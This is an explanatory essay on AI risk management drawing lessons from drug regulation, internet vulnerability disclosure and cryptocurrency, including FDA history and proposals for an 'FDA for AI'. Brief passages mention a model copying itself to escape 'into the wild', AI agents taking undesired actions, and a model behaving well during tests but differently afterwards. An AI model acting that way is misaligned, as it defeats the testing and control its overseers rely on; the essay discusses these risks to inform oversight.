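# What AI risk management can learn from medicines, the internet and cryptocurrency

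## Why AI is compared with medicines, the internet and cryptocurrency

Risk management means finding out what harm a product or activity could do, estimating how likely and serious it is, reducing it, and monitoring what remains. Banks and mining companies have long done this, but artificial intelligence (AI) companies started recently and mostly voluntarily. Before a summit in Paris in February 2025, several of them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published policies on managing the dangers of their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) criticized these practices for developing in isolation. It said that engineers were renaming old methods and that some of their safeguards bore little relation to the size of the risk.

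People in the AI debate have turned to older fields for help, including medicines, the internet and cryptocurrency. Each has a record of harm and of attempts to control it, but the timing of those controls differed considerably.

### Rules before release and rules after it

In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the US Senate's AI hearing of 16 May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham uses a ladder as an example to explain consumer protection. If the ladder doesn't work, you can sue the people who made it, but there are also standards for making ladders. Lawyers call such a standard an *ex ante* rule because it applies before the ladder is sold, and the lawsuit an *ex post* remedy because it comes after somebody has fallen.

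Ladder makers must meet standards, but they don't need a regulator's permission for each new model. Under approval regulation, a firm must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to allow or forbid its release. After release, regulators can play a role alongside the courts by collecting and analysing reports of harm while a product is in use, which is known as post-market surveillance. For AI, they would use incident reports, which are notices to an authority or the public that a system has caused or nearly caused serious harm.

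The choice of comparison affects who has to establish whether an AI model is safe. In *An FDA for AI?*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who had written a study of drug regulation as a model for AI for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Dunlop pointed out that under approval regulation the developer must show that the product is safe. When a government body only gets early access to a model, as the UK's AI Safety Institute had then arranged, the government has to find any dangers itself.

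Regulating a product before release takes time and money, even if the product turns out to be harmless. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the habit of quickly passing new laws for new technology from the printing press to generative AI, and argues that this habit is intuitive but often wrong. Waiting until a product causes harm is reasonable for ladders, because the injured person knows what broke and who made it. The case for acting earlier rests on products where the injured person may not know these things.

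### How the comparisons entered the AI debate

Medicines are the most strictly regulated of the three. According to Daniel G. Aaron's *The Fall of FDA Review* (2023), the US Congress has prohibited all marketing of drugs and certain other products until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews and approves the manufacturer's application. Stein and Dunlop describe oversight that starts in early research, continues after sale, and becomes stricter as a product gets riskier or more novel.

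Andrew Tutt, a US government lawyer, proposed something similar for software in *An FDA For Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016), dated 8 March 2016. The paper opens with a Google self-driving car that had hit a bus in California the month before. No central body existed to decide how many miles such a car should log before it was ready for the road. Tutt thought drugs were the right model because future algorithms, like drugs, might bring great benefits through mechanisms that people could not easily predict or explain.

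The longer version, Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* in the *Administrative Law Review* (2017), proposed that nobody could sell or distribute certain classes of new algorithm until an agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use, with satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. Tutt was not worried about software that predicts which films people will like. Tutt objected to relying on the courts because an algorithm may do small harms over a long time, or a severe one very rarely, and either is hard to trace to a responsible person. Lawsuits and lost reputation would then correct the makers too slowly.

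Tutt had cars, surgery and power grids in mind. At the 2023 hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor, applied the comparison to the new chatbots. When Senator John Kennedy demanded specific rules, Marcus first recommended an FDA-like safety review for anything about to reach a hundred million people, then an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. Kennedy wasn't sure he agreed. A month later, in *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) proposed stricter requirements for larger releases, modeled on clinical trials. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. A company planning a large release would have to present a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, to outside experts who could request more data. The proposal remains contested. In a 2026 framework, the White House told Congress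 not to create a new AI regulator, according to The Digital Chamber, a trade association.

Internet developers, by contrast, mostly put programs and websites online without asking anyone's permission, and dealt with security flaws as they came to light. American law also shielded companies from liability for what other people posted on their services, which Graham told the hearing was meant to let the internet flourish. Several senators described this as a mistake they did not want to repeat. Senator Christopher Coons said that Congress must not act as late on generative AI as it had on social media.

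Security researchers drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history, because the software industry had eventually learned to work with the outsiders who find its flaws. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) describes two ways companies encourage such reports. A vulnerability disclosure policy offers researchers recognition and a promise not to take them to court, and a bug bounty also pays them.

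In May 2018, *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms* proposed extending bug bounties to bias and deception in algorithms. Elazari Bar On, who wrote it as a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, objected that researchers who probed a company's algorithm from outside risked legal threats under US anti-hacking law, while companies paid millions to people who probed their security. She expected it to take years before a "bias bug" cost a company as much as a large data breach. By August 2021, Twitter had a bounty programme for AI flaws, but *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties* (Vanian, 2021) reported that the data scientist Patrick Hall was surprised such programmes were still rare. Researchers continued to object to the lack of legal protection. An open letter quoted by the Federation of American Scientists contrasts the safe harbours for ordinary security research with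 the few protections for AI safety research. OpenAI now runs a public bounty for safety and abuse risks, including those that would not count as security vulnerabilities.

Cryptocurrency is a kind of digital asset that people can hold and exchange through software, without a bank or other intermediary. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency* (2026), a report for US legislators, lists its key features: users go by pseudonyms, no central party runs the network, and nobody needs permission to take part. Early adopters wanted a financial system that no authority could censor, so the lack of a supervisor was deliberate. In practice, however, centralised exchanges made possible the trading and speculation that make up most activity, and Gazi (2025), in *In Code We Trust*, argues that power is also concentrated in the governance of the major blockchains, the shared ledgers on which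 cryptocurrencies run.

By May 2026 the United States still had no overarching federal framework for cryptocurrency, a market that had peaked at $4 trillion in October 2025. A 2025 law, the GENIUS Act, does cover the issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens backed by reserves to keep their value steady against the dollar. For years regulators had applied older laws case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service, firms may therefore have broken rules for long periods before anyone acted, and the lack of regulation contributed to many failures and frauds that hurt consumers.

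People have brought cryptocurrency into the AI debate for quite different purposes, the earliest of which was technical. In an essay published on 4 July 2016, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that cryptoeconomics and research on risks to human survival are attempting the same thing. Both are trying to use a simple, dumb system, inflexible once it exists, to regulate a complex, smart one whose behaviour nobody can predict. *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol*, a post on a research forum, opens by quoting this claim. Spartz later reposted the essay for people who work on such risks, in *Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*.

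Others made the comparison when arguing about government regulation. On 2 June 2023, just over two weeks after the Senate hearing, Casey (2023), in *What AI Governance Can Learn From Crypto's Decentralization Ethos*, responded to calls for state intervention by arguing that centralised regulation would not be enough. Allen (2025), a law professor, drew a warning from financial technology more broadly, reviewing ten years of "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out new financial products under relaxed rules, and finding that the benefits of innovation were limited in both financial technology and generative AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported that technology leaders had put $50 million into a political fund to elect allies of light AI regulation, following the cryptocurrency industry's success in the 2024 elections.

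### Five questions for any comparison

Surface likeness persuades people easily, as psychologists who study analogy have found. Whether a method of control will work on a new product depends on plainer facts:

1. What exactly do the rules cover?
2. Can anyone measure the harm before release?
3. Can anyone recall or repair the product?
4. Is there an adversary?
5. Who bears the harm?

The questions are easy to answer for Graham's ladder. Everyone knows what a ladder is. A tester can load the rungs until they bend, and the result will hold for the ladder in your garage. If a batch has bad welds, the maker can announce a recall and buyers can return their ladders to the shop. Nobody looks for ways to make ladders collapse. Burglars do use them, but ladder standards aren't meant to prevent burglary. The person who gets hurt is usually the one standing on the ladder.

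With AI, the first difficulty is defining what to regulate. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, what a licensing law should cover. Altman said a threshold of computing power would be easiest, but it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold of capability, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to implement. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted to regulate particular uses instead. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

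Drug regulators have less of this problem, since a firm seeks approval for a particular compound and a stated use. The problem is considerable in cryptocurrency, where people have argued for about a decade over whether tokens are securities or commodities, which helps decide which of two US agencies has authority over them. Even bug reporting depends on what counts as a bug. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors with 320 AI incidents. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, which reports the same research, found that the vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned the safety of content.

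The comparison with medicines appeals mainly because drugs are tested before release. Tutt wants tests for learning algorithms because nobody can foresee how they will fail, but the same unpredictability makes a passed test less reassuring. Drug trials avoid this problem by counting what happens to patients, whether or not anyone can explain how the drug works. That works well when everyone takes the drug for the same illness, but it is less clear what to count when people use a model for almost anything. Stein conceded to Hendrix that the FDA's approach mainly suits risks that trials can discover, and that a trial is only a proxy for what happens later. Trials often also use surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about, as blood pressure does for heart attacks. Altman told the senators that society learns what a system can do by living with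 early, imperfect versions of it, though he added that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it.

Learning from a product's release is safer when its maker can undo mistakes. A software vendor, unlike a ladder maker, can send a repair to distant machines, and a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model, however, has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run or change the model and nobody can recall the copies. The power to "call things back" that Marcus asked for would not apply to those copies. A decentralised cryptocurrency network poses a similar problem because there may be no company to receive a recall order. Drug regulators can have a medicine removed from pharmacies, but they cannot recall doses that patients have already taken.

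Most methods of risk management deal with accidents or the weather. AI Frontiers observes that some of the most important AI risks come from people who misuse a model or from AI agents that take undesired actions, and it recommends learning from cybersecurity. Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when there is an adversary, because software that withstood last year's attackers may not withstand the next ones. The model itself would be the adversary in one of the tests Altman proposed, which checks whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild".

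The last question is about externalities, harms that fall on people other than the maker or buyer of a product. In AI Frontiers' example, a terrorist uses an AI system to develop a bioweapon, and society bears the harm instead of the developer. With medicines, the benefits and risks mostly fall on the same patient, so a drug regulator can weigh them on the patient's behalf. The buyer of an AI system may be satisfied with a product that endangers strangers, in which case customer complaints will not make it safer. AI Frontiers suggests borrowing from environmental risk assessment, which normally deals with harm to outsiders. Customers of failed cryptocurrency firms have borne much of the loss themselves, which makes them more like the person on the ladder.

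## Drug approval: from the poisonings of 1937 to the modern clinical trial

For three decades, the US food and drug law of 1906 dealt mainly with what sellers claimed about their ingredients. A company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Congress ended this in 1938 and extended the rules in 1962, both times after a drug had killed or maimed children.

### The elixir of 1937

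Sulfanilamide worked well against streptococcal infections, and for some time patients had safely taken it as tablets or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity. The company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". The solvent destroyed patients' kidneys, killing 71 adults and 34 children (The Scientist, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*).

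Selling a toxic drug was legal, so the FDA could seize the product only on a technicality. The label was false because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to ensure its recovery. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, reading thousands of order slips and tracking down 200 salesmen. One woman told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle, but she had thrown it out of a window, and he found it unbroken in the alley. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that the company had distributed, and those six gallons caused all the deaths.

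A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The firm's owner said he had met a legitimate professional demand and did not feel responsible.

Under the 1938 Act, a firm had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes several weaknesses in the law. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Firms generally did not have to show that a drug worked. The FDA sometimes insisted on this for deadly conditions that already had a proven treatment, reasoning that a worthless drug is unsafe if patients take it instead of a good one. Firms could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for research, with almost no supervision.

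### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The German firm Chemie Grünenthal had developed the drug as a safer alternative to barbiturate sedatives, and it was already on sale in dozens of countries, where some doctors recommended it for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist it had just hired. According to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she refused to approve it despite constant pressure from the company, because the evidence was inadequate, especially on the effects of long-term use. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* adds that she asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

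In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that he suspected thalidomide of causing severe malformations. When he asked the parents of affected babies specifically about the drug, half reported that the mother had taken it. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the toll at about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, in addition to many deaths in the womb.

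Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but Merrell had already distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. This was legal because the tablets were "investigational", and the doctors had no duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Estimates of how many of the patients were pregnant range from 207 to 624. The FDA identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug. In the 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the political scientist Seidman counts ten, including only babies whose mothers got the drug from domestic sources and took it in the first three months of pregnancy. Seidman attributes the narrow escape to luck and to a degree of courage that no system should expect from its officials.

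Thalidomide's danger was also much harder to detect than antifreeze's. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* points out that the drug does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most commonly used laboratory animals. A firm could have run the obvious animal tests and found nothing. Kelsey could refuse the drug without knowing what was wrong with it, because the company had to show that it was safe.

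Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its high prices, and his bill was in trouble until he told the press about thalidomide in July 1962. Congress dropped his price controls and passed the rest that October. The new law made several changes:

- A firm needed "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that its drug was effective as well as safe.
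- The FDA had to approve a drug explicitly, so silence no longer meant consent.
- Firms had to submit plans for human trials, and the FDA could stop a trial or order changes.
- With some exceptions, patients had to consent to taking part.
- Firms had to keep records of harmful effects and report them promptly.

The demand for proof of efficacy came from Kefauver's complaint that companies were charging high prices for drugs of doubtful value. It would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. The new law also authorised a review of about 4,000 drugs that had entered the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Expert panels found only 12 percent of them effective for everything their makers claimed. After years of further analysis and litigation, the FDA concluded that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

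### From the laboratory to the label

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application with its animal results, manufacturing details, study plans and information about the researchers. The FDA has 30 days to review the application, and can put the trial on hold if, for example, it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. There are then usually three phases of trials, which the FDA's patient guide *Step 3* describes roughly as follows.

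| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and work out how to design Phase III | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits a specific group, and look for rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

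Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that 6 or 7 percent of drugs that enter human trials succeed.

Phase III trials normally compare patients who take the drug with a control group that takes a placebo or an existing treatment. Without a control group, a doctor can't tell whether the drug helped or the patients would have recovered anyway. Before 1962, much of the evidence firms submitted amounted to testimonials from doctors.

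The company then files a New Drug Application. The FDA guide says the application needs adequate data from two large controlled trials, though some drugs now reach the market on less. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists at the agency examine the data and weigh the benefits against the risks for the proposed use. If they approve the drug, the company may promote it only for its demonstrated effects and must state the side effects. Doctors may still prescribe it for other purposes.

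Even a good Phase III trial will miss some harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is about a 74 percent chance that none of them will develop it. Oversight therefore continues for as long as the drug is on the market, and some of the best-known failures, such as the painkiller Vioxx, were discovered only after approval.

### Why a firm pays to test its own product

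The 1962 law made drug applications much longer. According to Seidman, the manufacturer Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 73 for one in 1948, 430 for one in 1958 and 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962. It submitted slightly more than 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. These were different drugs, and a longer file isn't necessarily a better one. But no company would have paid for so much evidence if it could have sold the drug without it.

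A drug firm in an unregulated market has reasons not to look too closely for side effects. If a trial reveals one, the firm has paid for a result that hurts its sales. If it runs no trial, doctors will rarely discover the side effect, since each sees too few patients and has no control group. Seidman cites testimony that manufacturers made broader claims for their drugs and gave less information about hazards in Latin America, where markets were relatively free, than in the United States.

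When a firm needs permission to sell a drug, it can't enter the market without the required evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. The institute considers producing this knowledge as important as keeping bad drugs off the market, and this benefit is one reason people have proposed similar rules for AI. The institute also finds that the FDA has less power once a drug is on sale, because the firm already has the permission it wanted.

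The approval standard also affects which drugs firms choose to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) points out that if the standard is too loose, firms may test many unpromising drugs in the hope of getting lucky. Suppose a company privately believes that its drug is useless, and a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses $200 million as the cost of a large trial, within a wide range of published estimates. At that cost, running the trial is profitable on average only if approval would be worth more than $200 million divided by 0.05, or $4 billion. If the regulator requires two successful trials, the chance of passing both by luck is 0.25 percent. Even if the company pays for the second trial only after passing the first, approval would have to be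 worth about $84 billion.

A company with good reason to believe in its drug faces much better odds and will pay for the trials. The cost of testing therefore discourages firms from submitting drugs they privately doubt. The same logic suggests a looser standard for less lucrative drugs, which *Sharp Results* says the FDA might consider. Drugs for rare diseases are the obvious worry, because a company may never recover the cost of testing even a good one. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, which no company wants to develop, to the period after the 1962 law.

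### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a harmful drug or delay a good one. Both mistakes can kill people, and one way to compare them is to multiply the size of each loss by its probability.

A hypothetical drug treats a deadly disease. If it is good, it will save 2,000 lives a year. If it is harmful, it will kill 3,000 people before doctors notice and the FDA removes it a year later. On the evidence so far, it has an 80 percent chance of being good. The FDA can approve it now or wait a year for another trial, which we'll assume would settle the question.

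| Decision | Deaths if the drug is good (80%) | Deaths if the drug is harmful (20%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 0 | 3,000 | 0.2 × 3,000 = 600 |
| Wait a year | 2,000 | 0 | 0.8 × 2,000 = 1,600 |

The regulator should approve this drug now, despite a one in five chance of a disaster. In general, approval is better when *qH* is less than (1 − *q*)*B*, where *q* is the probability that the drug is harmful, *H* is the number of deaths it would then cause, and *B* is the number of lives a good drug would save during the wait. With these numbers, approval is better as long as the probability of harm is below 40 percent.

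Now suppose the drug is a sedative that prevents at most ten deaths a year. The expected deaths are 8 from waiting and 600 from approving, so the FDA should wait. It should approve without the extra trial only if the probability of harm is below about one in 300. An FDA lawyer made the same point to Seidman in the 1970s, saying that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. In 1998 the FDA did allow Celgene to sell thalidomide, for a complication of leprosy, and doctors now also use it against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The initial programme required doctors and patients to register, and required women to use two forms of contraception and take monthly pregnancy tests.

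Real trials can also give the wrong answer, and statisticians design them to limit how often this happens. A type I error is concluding that a treatment works when it doesn't, and a type II error is missing a real benefit. Studies commonly aim for a type I error rate of 5 percent and a type II error rate of 10 or 20 percent. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls these values arbitrary because they are usually set without considering the consequences of each mistake. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA's 2026 draft guidance would let some trials depart from the usual limit on type I errors if the agency agrees and the firm can justify the design in other ways.

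The officials making the decision also have careers to think about. In the example, the people killed by a bad approval can be identified, and their families can testify before Congress. The people who die during a delay would mostly never know that a drug could have saved them. If an official counts each of those deaths as a quarter of a visible one, waiting seems to cause 400 deaths and approving 600, so the official waits and a thousand more people die on average. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held too many hearings criticising approvals to count, while he could not find one in the agency's history about a failure to approve.

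### Peltzman and the drug lag

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure how the 1962 law had affected the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the law was responsible, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, around 25 more than companies actually introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

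Peltzman's analysis of sales suggested that the missing drugs would have been useful. If salesmen had been fooling doctors before 1962, new drugs should have lost sales as doctors learned from experience, but on average they did not. Peltzman estimated that consumers were losing $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs they never got, and another $50 million through weaker price competition. In return, a pessimistic reading of the American Medical Association's drug evaluations suggested that the law saved at most $100 million to $150 million in wasted spending, and less than half of that after allowing for doctors' learning. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases. Peltzman thought that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same results.

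The pharmacologist William Wardell reached a similar conclusion by comparing the United States with Britain, where rules had tightened less. The United States introduced 13% more new chemical entities than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. Wardell also looked at individual medicines and concluded that Britain had gained from having effective drugs sooner without suffering much more from side effects. The American delay became known as the "drug lag".

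The FDA defended itself at Senate hearings in 1973. Its officials said that the decline had begun before 1962, which was true, but Peltzman's model already accounted for it. They also said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the FDA's criteria for importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Americans couldn't get. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, answered that the analysis depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody could name.

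A better objection to the study is that its forecast rests on only 15 yearly observations and assumes that nothing else changed in the 1960s that would have slowed the discovery of drugs. The British comparison makes this less worrying, at least for the existence of a decline. The larger problem is that the study uses sales to measure what a drug is worth. A doctor who sees a patient recover after taking a useless pill may well prescribe it again, so steady sales don't prove that the drug works. The FDA later found that about a third of the drugs from 1938 to 1962 were ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors' experience had left little for a regulator to do. This finding doesn't refute Peltzman's figures, because the FDA counted drugs regardless of how many people bought them. Still, the evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs is considerably stronger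 than the evidence that the reduction left patients worse off. An economist working for a government review panel concluded that the available data didn't allow firm judgments about the overall effect.

Wardell's argument was harder for the FDA to dismiss because it named specific drugs. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and some of its staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had been able to block them. In 1974 Richard Crout, the head of its Bureau of Drugs, withdrew the claim that Americans were missing nothing. He told senators that some drugs available only abroad offered potential gains, and that any lag in important drugs was an inevitable result of the legal standards, but he still opposed repeal. The FDA had meanwhile reassigned some of its most cautious reviewers, and an official investigation later found that it had done so by improper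 and sometimes unlawful methods.

### AIDS and the faster routes

In the 1980s, AIDS patients drew public attention to the people waiting for drugs. They had a fatal disease and few treatments, and many were willing to accept risks that the FDA would not take on their behalf. In October 1988, the activist group ACT UP protested at the agency's headquarters in Maryland to demand quicker access to experimental drugs. Activists later lobbied for access to thalidomide, which researchers wanted to test against the severe weight loss that AIDS can cause. According to *Thalidomide*, FDA official Janet Woodcock warned that tight restrictions might spread the drug more widely through buyers' clubs and pill-sharing, where nobody would control its use.

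The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, partly in response to the AIDS campaign. It lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as the size of a tumour, which can be measured sooner than survival. This reduces the risk of delay but increases the risk of mistaken approval, since a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. Other routes followed, including "fast track" in 1997 and "breakthrough therapy" in 2012, which requires preliminary clinical evidence of an improvement. A separate 1992 law required companies to pay fees when they applied for approval, so the FDA could review drugs faster without necessarily lowering its standards. The AI Now Institute objects that these fees give the industry leverage over its regulator.

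These routes are no longer unusual. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of approved products had used an expedited route or a special designation, such as the one for orphan drugs. More than one in ten approvals since 1992 relied on accelerated approval. According to the study, the reforms increased the number of medicines approved, but that doesn't show that patients are better off. Peltzman's critics had similarly pointed out that a fall in the number of new drugs didn't show that patients were worse off.

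The best evidence for faster approval comes from an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* returns to the 1973 question with more recent cases and finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, both for health and for the wider economy. *B* in the earlier calculation was enormous because every month of delay left a whole population exposed to COVID-19. Most new drugs are for smaller or slower problems, so a few more months of testing does much less harm.

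## The attempts to create an "FDA for AI"

Tutt and Marcus proposed an FDA-like regulator for AI without working out most of the details. Two research institutes later worked out more of them but disagreed about what such a regulator should approve.

### What the proposals would require

*Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute study that Stein and Dunlop discussed with Hendrix, draws on interviews with 20 experts. It compares the most capable AI models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category, which includes pacemakers. Stein and Dunlop concluded that the models were at least as complex as these devices and might pose equally severe risks.

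Under one proposed "FDA for AI", a developer would notify a regulator before a large training run and would document the model and its data. Once the model was ready, outside auditors would test it and the regulator would decide whether to allow its release. A company that wanted to use the model for something risky, such as medical advice, might need a second approval. After release, developers would have to disclose incidents, including near misses, and an ombudsman might take complaints from the public. If a model proved harmful, its developer, the companies using it and the websites hosting it would have to restrict or withdraw it.

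Stein and Dunlop want the regulator to have as much money as nuclear or aviation regulators, partly from fees on the industry. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had a revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. Stein and Dunlop admit that the cost of compliance could favour large companies, and suggest lighter requirements for small ones with few users.

The AI Now Institute asked a group of lawyers, doctors, computer scientists and former officials whether AI needed an FDA. Many answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute thinks the FDA's method suits finished applications, such as a program that ranks job applicants, because testers know what the program is for. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses, so the institute would require its developer to document the model and its training data. This would help others evaluate the applications built on it.

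Stein and Dunlop put their main approval gate at the model itself, because a flaw there can spread to every product that uses it. Their position is stronger for deliberate misuse, because someone can ask a model directly for help with a cyberattack, without going through an application that a regulator could have refused. But they concede that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts, and that regulators would need new methods to find a general-purpose model's unexpected abilities.

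The two institutes agree that regulators need much more information from developers. Drug companies give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, and its staff do their own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. Since 2007 the agency has had to share the analysis behind its approvals. Doctors and insurers can therefore refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they doubt, even if the FDA has approved it.

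AI companies mostly choose their own tests. One common method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The AI Now Institute objects that the company usually decides what the testers look for, and that red-teaming doesn't show whether the model is useful. It wants developers to produce evidence of benefits as well, since a regulator can't weigh harms against benefits that nobody has measured. Even if the regulator never refused a model, courts and other agencies could use the required records to investigate harm later.

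### Do frontier models meet the conditions?

The FDA's method relies on several facts about drugs and drug companies. In *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list these facts and ask whether they hold for frontier models. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA.

Carpenter and Ezell emphasise that approval regulation requires a veto as well as tests. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers of certain large models report test results, but it did not let officials block a release. A veto makes firms test more, as it did with drugs. It also gives firms that will soon need approval for another product a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. This should apply to AI developers too, because they release new models often.

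The regulator first has to know what it is approving. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can fine-tune an AI model by training it on extra data, or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change can make the model more dangerous than the version the regulator tested. Requiring a new approval for every change would produce more applications than the regulator could review, while requiring one for only a few changes would leave people using versions that no regulator had seen.

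These changes also make it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If one company's fine-tuned version of a model gives dangerous advice, a regulator can't be sure the other versions would too.

Identifying the firms is easier, at least for now, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Cheaper training methods could change this. Also, the company that deploys a model often didn't make it, and may lack the expertise or inside information to test it properly. Anyone can deploy an open-weight model.

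Risk is harder to measure for AI than for drugs. Drug regulators know most of the ways a drug can hurt people. They check for liver damage, for example, because many drugs strain the liver, and they can estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between AI harms that people can name but can't assign a probability to and harms that people haven't thought of.

Red-teaming helps only to a limited extent with the second problem because testers look for dangers they can imagine. Bank regulators had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their "stress tests" of whether banks could survive bad economic conditions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model may also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards, which a drug can't do.

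A model can pass a very large test and still cause harm. Suppose testers give a model a million random requests and get no dangerous answers. They can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. If the model handles a billion requests a day, it could still give about 3,000 dangerous answers daily. This calculation assumes that later users will make the same sorts of requests as the testers, but an attacker will look for one the testers didn't try.

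The regulator must also be able to verify that a firm has done the required tests. Drug trials involve hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians, so they are hard to hide. Supervision is still imperfect. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. AI developers, by contrast, can test a model entirely on their own computers, and they may not record the results in a form that outsiders can check.

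A company can train an AI model and use it internally without telling anyone, whereas a secret drug is of little commercial use because doctors must prescribe it and insurers must agree to pay. The best way to detect unreported training is probably through computing power, because frontier training needs large data centres whose owners could notice and report it. Stein and Dunlop's proposal for advance notice of training runs would help with honest developers, and monitoring data centres might catch some of the others.

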